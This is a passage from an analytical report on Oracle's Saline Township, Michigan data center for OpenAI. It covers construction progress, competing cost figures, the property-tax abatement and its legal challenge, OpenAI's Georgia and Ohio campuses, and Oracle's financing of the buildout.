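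In its announcement that day, Oracle said that all the campus buildings were "actively under construction" and that the first of the three data center buildings was "nearing completion." In April, the partners' financing announcement, published by Bank of America (2026), had mentioned work only on "the first data center buildings." Oracle added that delivery was on schedule but gave no date.

By "nearing completion," Oracle probably meant that the first building's structure was almost finished, not its power and cooling equipment. The March 12 satellite image that Epoch AI used showed only groundwork for the building, less than 12 weeks before Oracle's statement. A contractor can put up the frame and roof of a single-story building in that time, but the power and cooling equipment usually takes much longer. KBRA, which rated the Saline bonds, expected Walbridge to finish the first building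 in December, six months after the ceremony.

The hours worked also suggest that much remained to be done. Oracle said that more than 700 union workers had logged over 300,000 hours by June 1. At $100 an hour, a guess at the full cost of skilled labor, that comes to about $30 million. Oracle put site construction at more than $5 billion, so the labor to that point would have been less than 1 percent of the total. Labor normally makes up a far larger share of a construction budget, even when factories assemble some of the equipment.

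Work sped up over the summer. In late September, Oracle's *AI Data Centers* page reported that union workers had worked one million hours. About 700,000 of those hours were added in roughly 17 weeks, the equivalent of about 1,000 full-time workers, compared with an average closer to 270 between November and June. At the same assumed hourly rate, a million hours is still only 2 percent of the construction cost. That is compatible with finishing the last building in January 2028, as KBRA expected, but it makes December 2026 look ambitious for the first.

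### From a finished shell to running chips

Once Related Digital hands over a shell, Oracle still has to install and test the computers. That would take about six months if the work goes as Epoch AI assumes it will at Shackelford.

DTE is not due to start supplying power to the campus until January 2027, so the campus will almost certainly not be used for OpenAI's computing in 2026, even if the first shell is ready on time. Neither Oracle nor Related Digital appears to have announced a handover by early December.

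### The Saline River permit

Braddock (2026), in *Saline River at center of permit request*, reported on July 31 on a permit request involving the river and connected to the data center. If the permit covers drainage or construction near the river, a refusal could delay outdoor work or force a design change. The request did not stop work at the site, where workers logged hundreds of thousands of hours over the summer.

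The permit is less likely to limit the computers once they are running, because the closed-loop cooling system does not need a steady supply of river water. Oracle officials told WJR (2026) that the system needs to be filled only once. A stormwater or wastewater discharge permit could still affect operations, but it would not determine how much heat the cooling system can remove.

### Why the cost figures differ

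WXYZ called the project a $16 billion campus in its report on the ceremony, where Altman spoke of "tens of billions of dollars." Five weeks later, Oracle valued it at about $43 billion in an application for a local tax break. The lower figures leave out most or all of the computers, and the plans had not grown between the ceremony and the application.

| Figure | Source | What it appears to cover | Who pays first |
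|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | Consent judgment, October 2025 | Construction of the site and buildings | Landlord |
| More than $5 billion | Oracle, June 2026 | Site construction | Landlord |
| $7 billion | Press reports, October 2025 | The data center that Related Digital was to build | Landlord |
| $16 billion | Financing announcement, April 2026 | The shell, with financing costs and a reserve for overruns | Landlord, using bonds and equity |
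| $37.4 billion | Epoch AI's estimate | The working data center, including computers | Landlord for the shell, Oracle for the computers |
| About $43 billion | Oracle's tax application, July 2026 | Buildings and equipment | Landlord for the buildings, Oracle for the equipment |

The consent judgment did not give a public breakdown of the $4.8 billion, but it is close to Oracle's later figure for site construction. The landlord would need about $1.8 billion more if it had to cover the interest on its bonds from May 2026 until January 2028, when the last building is due. A contingency of 12.4 percent, the share KBRA reported, would add up to $2 billion. The remaining $7 billion or so of the $16 billion would have to cover land, fees and equipment such as transformers, generators and chillers, unless the construction figure already includes some of these costs.

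The increase from $7 billion to $16 billion may partly be a real rise in the cost of the shell, but without a breakdown of either figure, higher prices can't be separated from a broader definition of what is counted. There is less reason to think the whole project became more expensive, because the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI added to Stargate's total when it added the Michigan site in October 2025 was already somewhat more than the value in Oracle's application.

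Oracle has not published a price for the computer equipment, but the other figures suggest a range of $27 billion to $38 billion. The low end is the $43 billion minus the $16 billion project. The high end applies if the $43 billion excludes the landlord's interest, fees and reserves, because the buildings could then account for as little as $5 billion of it.

Epoch AI's estimate is near the bottom of that range. Its rule of thumb implies about $26 billion of servers and networking for the campus. If Oracle's $43 billion includes the full $16 billion project, the two equipment figures are only about $1 billion apart, and most of the difference between the totals comes from the buildings. The equipment figures agree fairly well, given that Epoch AI used average prices per gigawatt and Oracle presumably used its own plans.

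Oracle has to fund much of the equipment before OpenAI starts paying for the computing. It is likely to contribute more than the bondholders, Blackstone and Related Digital combined.

### The tax break and the equipment

Oracle applied to Saline Township for a 50% cut in property taxes on the campus for 12 years. The consent judgment already required the township to approve such a tax break, so the main dispute was over how much property the break would cover.

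On July 14, the township board approved the tax break for only the first $4.8 billion of value, the figure in the judgment. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) reported that the full request would have saved Oracle $147 million a year, while the smaller break was worth less than $20 million. Related Digital's spokeswoman called the decision inconsistent with the judgment. Three days later, the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap after its attorney warned that keeping it could lead to damages and legal costs, according to Planet Detroit (2026). Meerschaert reported that the break now applies to the full $43 billion.

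The difference between $4.8 billion and $43 billion is the best public evidence of how much equipment Oracle plans to install. The Michigan Legislature's *Act 198 of 1974* (1974), which governs the tax break, covers machinery and equipment as well as buildings, and Oracle asked for relief on both. The applicant was Oracle Cloud Services LLC rather than the landlord, which fits other evidence that Oracle will own the computers.

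However, the application shows what Oracle wanted the tax break to cover, not what it had committed to buy. Oracle had good reason not to understate the equipment's cost, because under the cap the township would have taxed anything above $4.8 billion at the full rate. News reports of the application also don't include which chips Oracle will buy or when. A reasonable reading is that Oracle planned to spend roughly $30 billion on equipment but could still change the amount and timing.

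When the board removed the cap, it kept one protection, a "clawback" provision that lets the township recover the unpaid taxes if the developer does not complete the project or the campus does not operate for the full 12 years. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) adds that failing to complete promised site improvements could also trigger it. At $147 million a year, the amount at risk would reach almost $1.8 billion by the end of the break. That gives Oracle another reason to keep the campus open, besides its rent and minimum electricity payments, although closing in the first year or two would cost it little under this provision.

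Oracle also benefits from a state tax break that did not depend on the township. A 2025 law exempts large data centers from state and local use taxes, which apply to goods bought for use in Michigan (Gardner, 2026, *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*). At the state's 6 percent rate, the exemption on $27 billion to $38 billion of equipment would be worth about $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion, at least as much as most of the 12-year property tax break. Oracle would get that saving as it bought the equipment, when it most needs the cash.

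### The challenge to the tax break

The township has given its approval, but the Michigan State Tax Commission must also issue a certificate. On August 12, Saline Township resident Kathryn Haushalter and her attorney, Ellis Boal, asked the commission to refuse it. They argue that the township never properly created the industrial development district that the law requires before a company can apply.

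A township has to hold a public hearing before it creates such a district. Saline Township scheduled one for September 10, 2025, the night its board refused to rezone the land. According to the published minutes, the hearing took place, but Boal says the video shows that it did not (WEMU, *Attorney challenges Saline Township tax break for Oracle's data center*, 2026). In the video, township attorney Fred Lucas tells board members after they reject the rezoning that they no longer need to hold the hearing, which supports Boal's account (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026). The board created the district on October 15, the day the court entered the consent judgment.

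Boal argues that the township can't fix the problem by holding a hearing now. A company has to apply within six months of starting construction, and Oracle's application gives February 6, 2026, as the start date. The deadline for a new application had therefore passed by August 6, six days before Boal and Haushalter sent their letter. The February date is open to question because Walbridge began work in November 2025. If the six months ran from November, they ended in May, and even the original application may have been late, depending on when Oracle filed it. But Oracle could argue that the earlier work was site preparation, or that the February date refers only to the property covered by its application.

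Lucas's remark makes Boal's account of the September meeting more convincing than the minutes. Even so, a missed hearing may not end the tax break. The consent judgment required the township to complete the hearing and create the district, so Related Digital could argue that the township had violated the judgment and ask the court for a remedy. Boal argues that the commission has no power to approve an application that did not meet the law's conditions, whoever was at fault.

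The commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. According to the Michigan State Tax Commission's *DRAFT Meeting Minutes August 18 2026* (2026), Boal introduced himself at that meeting and said he would speak about an abatement at a later one. The commission approved a batch of exemptions that day, but his remark suggests that Oracle's was not among them. Its next meeting was scheduled for October 20. Under the law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts* (1974), the commission has 60 days to decide on an approved application that it receives before October 31. If it received Oracle's application before then, the deadline would be the end of December at the latest.

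A refusal would raise Oracle's costs but would be unlikely to stop the project. Under its leases, Oracle would probably owe the extra $147 million a year. That is about 1 percent of what OpenAI would pay for a campus of this size at the average price in its $300 billion contract. The consent judgment, not the tax certificate, permits construction, so losing the tax break would not by itself reduce the campus's capacity or delay its opening.

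### Two forecasts of tax revenue

Oracle and OpenAI published very different tax forecasts on the day of the ceremony. Oracle expected an average of "well north of $150 million per year" for nearly two decades, while OpenAI expected $1 billion over the lease term. If the lease lasts 19 years, about as long as DTE's supply contract, Oracle's forecast would total at least $2.9 billion and OpenAI's would average about $53 million a year.

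Oracle's forecast fits the $43 billion valuation. Bridge Michigan reported that the campus would owe about $294 million a year in property tax at that value, or $147 million with the tax break. If Oracle paid half for 12 years and the full amount for the next seven, it would pay a total of $3.8 billion, or about $200 million a year on average. Oracle therefore probably included the computers in its June forecast, a month before residents learned of the $43 billion figure.

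Pitcock's December 2025 forecast was much lower, at $8 million a year for schools and at least $1.6 million for the township. Those amounts are closer to what the $4.8 billion valuation would produce at the same effective tax rate, which is about $33 million a year in total, or $16 million with the break. The forecast rose mainly because Oracle valued the campus differently, not because the township negotiated a better deal.

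OpenAI did not explain its $1 billion figure, but the other figures suggest two possibilities. OpenAI may have counted only the township's share. Oracle said Saline Township would receive almost half of the revenue, or about $500,000 per resident, which comes to $1.15 billion for 2,300 residents. But OpenAI said the money would also support county and state schools and services, which makes this less likely. OpenAI may instead have left out the computers. If the tax were halved for the whole lease, a $16 billion campus would produce about $55 million a year, very close to OpenAI's average. But the tax break lasts only 12 years, so OpenAI would have had to ignore the higher payments afterward or assume that the buildings would lose value.

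Oracle's estimate that half the money would go to the township is also doubtful. According to township documents Bridge Michigan obtained, about $105 million of the $147 million a year would go to state and local education and $27 million to Washtenaw County. That leaves $15 million, about a tenth of the total, for the township and everyone else. Oracle may have counted the Saline-area schools in the township's half, but a resident reading its announcement could easily have expected the money to go to the township government.

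Oracle's total also depends on what equipment it keeps on the campus after opening. AI chips lose value quickly, and Michigan generally taxes equipment on a value that falls with age. To keep tax payments near $294 million a year in the 2040s, Oracle would have to replace the computers, probably more than once. *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026) reported that in July Oracle repeated its forecast of more than $150 million a year. Revenue would be considerably lower if Oracle kept the original chips until the lease ended, or left part of the campus empty after its contract with OpenAI expired.

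## July to November 2026: OpenAI's larger sites elsewhere

On July 22, 2026, the same month that Saline Township approved Oracle's tax break, OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia. On August 17, it announced a leased campus in Ohio with about eight times the Saline campus's IT power. Both projects are much larger than Saline, and Oracle has no announced part in either. OpenAI had already passed its original Stargate goal of 10 gigawatts. On April 29, its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had added more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days and was looking for more sites.

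### Georgia

The Georgia project, called Project Camellia, is in Effingham County, about 45 minutes from Savannah. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) described it as the first data center for which OpenAI is the lead developer and designer. According to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the local utility will deliver the 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI had not yet decided how to finance the project or who would operate it.

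Georgia Power has a 25-year agreement with OpenAI and can cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third, when the grid is under strain. This lets the utility build fewer new power plants. Baxtel's *OpenAI Secures Approval For 3.2GW Power Deal For Georgia Data Center* reports that the deal has been approved but Georgia Power has not disclosed what kind of generation it will add.

County leaders valued the project at $20 billion. OpenAI's Sachin Katti put it at more than $30 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). Even the higher figure probably excludes most of the computers. The campus's 3.2 gigawatts is facility power, which is about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4. A $30 billion project would therefore cost about $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb of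 $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. By the same rule, servers and networking would cost about another $60 billion in total.

### Ohio

The Ohio campus, PORTS-Pike, is in Pike County, partly on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants, will build, own and operate it. OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power for 20 years (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and SoftBank had together invested $1 billion in SB Energy a few months earlier, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

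The 10 gigawatts that some reports give as the size of the PORTS-Pike campus is the new electricity generation planned for it. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, put the cost of the power plant at $33 billion and that of the transmission lines at $4.2 billion. Most of the generation will burn natural gas. The first 800 megawatts of the campus, due in 2028, can largely use the utility AEP's existing equipment. The rest needs new plants and lines, and OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032.

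Nvidia will be the site's only supplier of AI chips and is guaranteeing part of the project's finances. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains how the guarantee works for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy can look for a new tenant or sell the property. Nvidia then generally covers the gap between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum, up to $105 billion in total. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays.

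NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* justifies the guarantee by saying that AI labs are growing faster than their credit can support. Oracle fills the same gap in Michigan, where the bondholders rely on its promise to pay the rent. But Nvidia is also helping to create a customer for its own chips. According to Fortune (2026), its shares fell about 4.5 percent at one point in July on reports that the guarantee could reach $250 billion, because investors worried about circular financing. Nvidia says the deal isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true if OpenAI's business grows as planned, but if it doesn't, Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantee.

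### Which of Oracle's jobs OpenAI takes on

In Michigan, Oracle rents the buildings, buys the electricity, owns and runs the computers, and sells the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI takes over some of these jobs at each new site.

| | Saline campus | Effingham County, Georgia | Pike County, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.4 GW of facility power | 3.2 GW of facility power | About 8 GW of IT power |
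| Developer of the buildings | Related Digital | OpenAI | SB Energy |
| Tenant | Oracle | None announced | OpenAI |
| Power source | Grid | Grid | Grid for the first 800 MW, then mostly new gas plants |
| Owner of the computers | Oracle | Not announced | Not announced |
| Operator of the computers | Oracle | Not announced | OpenAI |
| First power or capacity | January 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Full size | December 2027 to December 2028 | 2032 | 2032 |
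| Oracle's part | Tenant, chip owner and cloud supplier | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI wrote that SB Energy would operate the Ohio data center, while Nvidia wrote that OpenAI would "build and operate" an AI factory there. Both statements can be true if SB Energy looks after the buildings, power and cooling, and OpenAI runs the computers.

By doing these jobs itself, OpenAI avoids paying Oracle a profit, but it loses Oracle's help with the upfront cost. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, three to four times OpenAI's current annual revenue. OpenAI could still ask another company to buy the chips and rent them to it. At Nvidia's price per gigawatt, the chips for Saline would cost $35 billion to $46 billion, near or above the top of the range that Oracle's tax application suggests.

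OpenAI gains control over when to install and replace equipment, but in Ohio it has given up its choice of chip supplier for 20 years under the exclusive deal with Nvidia. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom but could not use it there.

OpenAI faces less risk from delays in Ohio than Oracle does in Michigan, because OpenAI starts paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available, while Oracle's rent starts on a fixed date even if the building isn't ready. But OpenAI faces more risk from weak demand, because it would owe rent in Ohio for 20 years, compared with the roughly five years reported for its contract with Oracle. Nvidia's guarantee protects SB Energy and its lenders but would not relieve OpenAI of the debt.

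On November 5, OpenAI also pledged to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need, and to reduce their power use when demand is high, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the promise to pay applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. That wording excludes Saline, where DTE's customers will help pay for the substation.

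### OpenAI's other suppliers

Oracle remains OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by a small market-news outlet, counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI, excluding leases such as the one in Ohio. Oracle's share is about $300 billion, or 41 percent. The public documents behind the tally do not show whether OpenAI could cancel that contract.

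Microsoft is next, at $250 billion with no published timetable. Amazon's share is $138 billion over eight years, part of it for 2 gigawatts of capacity using its own Trainium chips, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese news report from September by 鲍 and 张. The remaining $42.4 billion is split between the cloud company CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras.

鲍 and 张 put Oracle's total contracted capacity with OpenAI at 6 gigawatts, most of it still under development. Epoch AI's estimates for the five Stargate sites with Oracle's chips, including Abilene, add up to 5.9 gigawatts of IT power. The close match is some further evidence that the companies measure their agreements in IT power.

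OpenAI is also adding smaller suppliers. In November, TensorWave agreed to provide 457 megawatts for six years using AMD chips, according to Dina's *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (2026). That is nearly half of Saline's IT power, but TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed at the time. According to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), TensorWave expects to operate more than 450 megawatts by early 2028, a thirteenfold increase in little more than a year.

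OpenAI has separate agreements with chipmakers, including one with AMD for 6 gigawatts. Nvidia counts about 12 gigawatts of its own equipment in OpenAI's commitments through 2030. Adding these figures to the site totals would count much of the same capacity twice, because many of the chips would be installed at those sites.

### Michigan's share of the larger total

OpenAI's latest published total for computing in use appears to be about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, according to a company graphic described by Converge Digest. Reaching the company's target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 would take growth of about 74 percent a year, slower than the roughly threefold annual growth shown in the graphic. Most of the Stargate program is still unbuilt. Oracle said in September that it had delivered 618 megawatts at Abilene, according to Epoch AI, and the other campuses were not yet running.

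The table compares Saline's 988 megawatts with several totals. All but the last use IT power, with Georgia's supply divided by 1.4.

| What the total includes | Total | Saline's share |
|---|---|---|
| The seven Stargate sites in the April survey | 6.9 GW | 14% |
| Those sites plus Georgia and Ohio at full size | 17.2 GW | 6% |
| Capacity at the nine sites due by the end of 2028 | About 8 GW | 12–13% |
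| OpenAI's target for 2030 | 30 GW, measure not stated | 3–5% |

Using facility power for the nine sites also puts Saline's share at about 6 percent. The third total includes 800 megawatts in Ohio and up to a fifth of the Georgia project. The Georgia portion is a guess because OpenAI has not published the size of the first phase. The site totals exclude capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller suppliers, so Saline's share of all OpenAI's computing will be lower.

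The 6 percent figure counts a gigawatt planned for 2032 the same as one under construction. Saline already has its leases, power contract and financing. In Ohio, the developer of the first gas plant, which would supply about 2 gigawatts, still needs a state certificate. It hopes to start construction in early 2027 and begin operating the plant in the third quarter of 2028. AEP also needs approval for a 50-mile transmission line. In July, Ohio's environmental agency asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species before it would continue reviewing a water permit. OpenAI says the development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

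Political opposition could also slow the newer sites. Georgia senator Raphael Warnock visited Effingham County and called for a statewide moratorium on data center construction, with exceptions for projects that meet certain conditions (Senator Warnock's office, *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*). As a US senator, he can't impose one. But on November 3, voters around the country approved dozens of measures to limit AI infrastructure, and Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on construction. New limits are more likely to affect sites where work has barely begun than Saline, where a court judgment already permits the buildings.

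If OpenAI completes the new sites, they could account for an even larger share of its computing in the 2030s than of its power use, because they would have newer chips.

### The case that OpenAI will need the campus

OpenAI says it is short of computing now. In September, a person familiar with its figures told the New York Times' DealBook that the company felt its computing was very inadequate, according to 鲍 and 张. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI was looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts while the large ones were under construction. It would need about 40 of these smaller sites to match Saline, and would have little reason to seek them if it had computing to spare.

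CGTN (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending on inference rose fourfold in 2025. Agents could raise it further. An agent calls the model many times to complete a task, so one request can use far more computing than an ordinary chat reply. The effect on spending is hard to measure because OpenAI has not published how much of its computing goes to agents.

In July, OpenAI raised its forecast for computing costs through 2030 from about $600 billion to $750 billion, mainly because of new cloud deals, according to Quartz (2026). The forecast reflects OpenAI's expectations and doesn't establish how much customers will buy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present an ambitious plan.

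Suitable buildings are scarce too. Broadcom has said that land, power and data center shells will determine when its chips for OpenAI can enter service. A powered building in Michigan would therefore be useful to OpenAI even if it could get chips elsewhere.

### The case for doubt

OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below internal expectations. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. In October, the company had reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year (虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026)).

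Two months of flat revenue are not much evidence about 2028. Landymore (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Revenue is also about five times its June 2025 level. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly.

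The size of OpenAI's future bills is a more serious problem. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI now earns from all its customers. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to 虎嗅网. It has cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which could cover losses at that rate for about three years. OpenAI could therefore struggle to pay for the Saline campus even if it needs the capacity.

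Cheaper AI could also reduce the need for new data centers. OpenAI expects greater efficiency to lower the cost of running its models. If the cost per task falls faster than the number of tasks grows, OpenAI will need fewer chips. That did not happen in 2025, when its total inference costs quadrupled. Its adjusted gross margin also fell from 40 to 33 percent, so costs took up a larger share of revenue.

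### The years that matter for Michigan

Most of this evidence describes 2025 and 2026, before the campus opens. The shortage could ease by 2028 as other sites come online, and revenue could recover with a better model. The cash forecast for 2027 and the computing forecast through 2030 do cover the campus's first years, but OpenAI made the computing forecast before its revenue stalled.

By the end of 2028, Ohio is due to provide only a tenth of its eventual capacity, and Georgia will be in its first phase at most, so OpenAI would have trouble replacing Saline with either site if its demand keeps growing. That could change around 2032, when the two new sites are due to reach full size, with about ten times Saline's IT power between them, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reported to end. If OpenAI then had more computing than it needed, Michigan would be easier to give up than Ohio, where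 it would still owe rent for many years.

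## October to December 2026: whether Oracle can pay for and deliver the capacity

Oracle has to buy and install a campus's chips, and usually start paying rent, before OpenAI pays for any computing there. It is doing this at several campuses at once, so its spending has grown much faster than its income from AI. On October 28, 2026, Oracle's executives told investors how they planned to get through the most expensive years. On November 20, the company announced that it had all the money needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI, which includes the Saline campus.

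### Spending before income

Oracle's fiscal year ends on May 31. *Oracle, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that the company's capital spending rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly because of data centers. That was $5.7 billion more than Oracle had forecast, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026). In the same year, Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling shares (Oracle, 2026).

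The table adds the following quarter. Its capital spending and free cash flow figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and the rest come from Oracle's September results (2026). Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending.

| | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23 billion |
| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
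| Free cash flow | –$23.7 billion | –$5.4 billion |
| Remaining performance obligations at the end | $638 billion | $664 billion |

Results for the quarter that ended on November 30 do not appear to have come out by December 5.

Saline will need a large share of this spending. Oracle's tax application suggests the campus will need $27 billion to $38 billion of equipment, equal to roughly half to two thirds of the company's total capital spending in fiscal 2026. Oracle can spread the purchases over at least two fiscal years because the buildings are due in stages until January 2028.

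Oracle's current debt can only be estimated, at about $146 billion before subtracting repayments. That is the $92.6 billion it owed at the end of fiscal 2025, plus $43 billion of new debt in fiscal 2026 and another $10 billion from November 2026. Oracle owed $108.1 billion at one point during fiscal 2026. The estimate excludes the $14 billion of bonds on the Michigan buildings because the landlord owes that money.

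Oracle does not break down its remaining performance obligations by customer in its results. The market-news site Parameter attributed more than half of June's $638 billion to OpenAI. This is plausible because OpenAI's $300 billion contract alone would be 47 percent of that total, and the contract does not cover Abilene. In September, Oracle expected to recognize about half of the $664 billion in obligations as revenue within 36 months.

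The value of these obligations depends on the customers' ability to pay. In its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026), Oracle acknowledged that its data center leases typically don't match the length of its customer contracts. Its lease at the Saline campus, for example, probably runs more than a decade past its contract with OpenAI. If an important customer could not pay, Oracle could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space."

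### The investor-day plan

At the October event in Las Vegas, Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, forecast that capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall. According to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Oracle's targets were for free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had generally expected it to be negative that year.

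Oracle also said it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional capital through 2030 and would fund its growth with its own cash starting in fiscal 2029, according to trend's *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (2026). The limit does not apply to refinancing existing debt. Maxson called the $20 billion the final amount needed for this round of investment.

Investors liked the plan, and Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent that day, although they had fallen about 60 percent since the company's investor event a year earlier. The analyst Anurag Rana thought the forecast could ease fears that heavy spending would continue beyond the next two years. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, was less sure that the math was sound.

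Oracle raised the $20 billion almost immediately. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reported that in early November Oracle sold $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of debt at interest rates of 7 to 8.5 percent. Together with $20 billion of shares sold over the summer, these sales completed the $40 billion Oracle planned to raise in fiscal 2027. In April, investors had accepted about 7 percent on Oracle's own bonds due in 2045.

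The word "final" warrants some caution. In June, Oracle did not expect to issue any more debt in calendar 2026, but five months later it sold another $10 billion. The $40 billion total stayed the same, so only the timing of its fundraising changed. But Oracle also exceeded its spending forecast for fiscal 2026, and in its June annual report it expected capital spending to keep rising in fiscal 2027 "and in the following fiscal years."

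### What "fully funded" covers

Oracle posted its November 20 statement on X one minute after the stock market closed. It wrote that any coming media reports to the contrary were "incorrect and wrong" but, as Dina noted, did not identify them. Oracle also dismissed further private talks with vendors as "just additional options," which suggests that it expected a story about those talks.

Oracle counted vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer the money for a purchase or lets it pay over time, as part of the funding it already had. If a supplier delivered $10 billion of servers and accepted payment over four years, Oracle could collect money from OpenAI before it had paid for most of the machines. But Oracle would still owe the full price if OpenAI stopped paying.

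Oracle's statement gives no amount, supplier or repayment schedule for this financing, which makes the free cash flow targets harder to interpret. Under US accounting rules, repaying long-term credit from a seller generally counts as a financing payment rather than capital spending. Oracle could therefore report $30 billion of free cash flow and still owe part of it to suppliers.

Customers also provide money by paying for chips in advance or supplying their own. In June, Oracle put the value of such arrangements at $75 billion. For fiscal 2027, it forecast capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion but expected customers to cover $20 billion to $25 billion of that. Outlook Business reported that Maxson gave no timeline for the customers' repayments, so Oracle may have to cover some of the cost until they pay.

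Oracle's expected cash for fiscal 2027 roughly covers its planned spending. The company expects to spend no more than $70 billion of its own cash on capital projects. It has raised $40 billion, so about $30 billion must come from its operations, which produced $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Dividends will take about $6 billion, and some debt will fall due, but Oracle expects revenue to grow by about a third.

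Fiscal 2028 depends much more on growth. 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the September earnings call, reports that capital spending in the previous quarter was $28 billion before subtracting customers' prepayments and $18 billion after. Prepayments therefore probably made up about $10 billion of the $23 billion in cash from operations. The other $13 billion is equivalent to $52 billion a year.

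If Oracle's own capital spending stays near $70 billion in fiscal 2028, its cash from operations, excluding prepayments, would have to grow by more than a third to cover it. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single quarter, and Oracle has not published a spending figure for that year. But the $300 billion contract is due to start bringing in more than $30 billion a year in fiscal 2028. "Fully funded" probably means Oracle will not need more money from investors as long as its customers, including OpenAI, pay on time.

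Investors financed the Saline buildings in April, and the computers are part of the contract that Oracle says it can now fulfill. If Oracle is right, no part of the campus still needs money from a new lender or shareholder. But Oracle did not break the money down by site, so there is no public budget for Saline's chips.

### If OpenAI cannot pay

Oracle's statement answers doubts about whether it could raise enough money but does not address OpenAI's finances. The report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year came out after the statement. An additional $20 billion in cash helps Oracle finish the campuses, but it also means Oracle could have spent more before any missed payment from OpenAI.

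If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would soon miss its investor-day targets. OpenAI is supposed to pay an average of $60 billion a year, so half a year without payments would cost Oracle $30 billion, as much as the free cash flow it expects in fiscal 2029. Oracle would save some electricity and operating costs, but not the rent or the money already spent on chips. It would have to cut spending elsewhere, find other customers or abandon its limit on raising capital.

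Prepayments might not protect it much. Most of the $75 billion relates to contracts that Oracle added between December 2025 and May 2026, while the $300 billion contract dates from the previous summer. ii's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* reports that the recent additions are thought to include OpenAI, so OpenAI may have prepaid for some equipment, but there is no public evidence that it has done so for Saline.

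Oracle's best argument is that other customers would want the chips. On the September call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that Oracle had found a customer for every GPU (the type of chip used for most AI work) whose contract expired that quarter, at a price 20 percent higher. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old. Oracle's GPUs were in use 97.9 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that old AI chips can keep their value during a shortage. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if OpenAI gave up several gigawatts at once, because Oracle and OpenAI's other suppliers would probably be looking for new customers at the same time.

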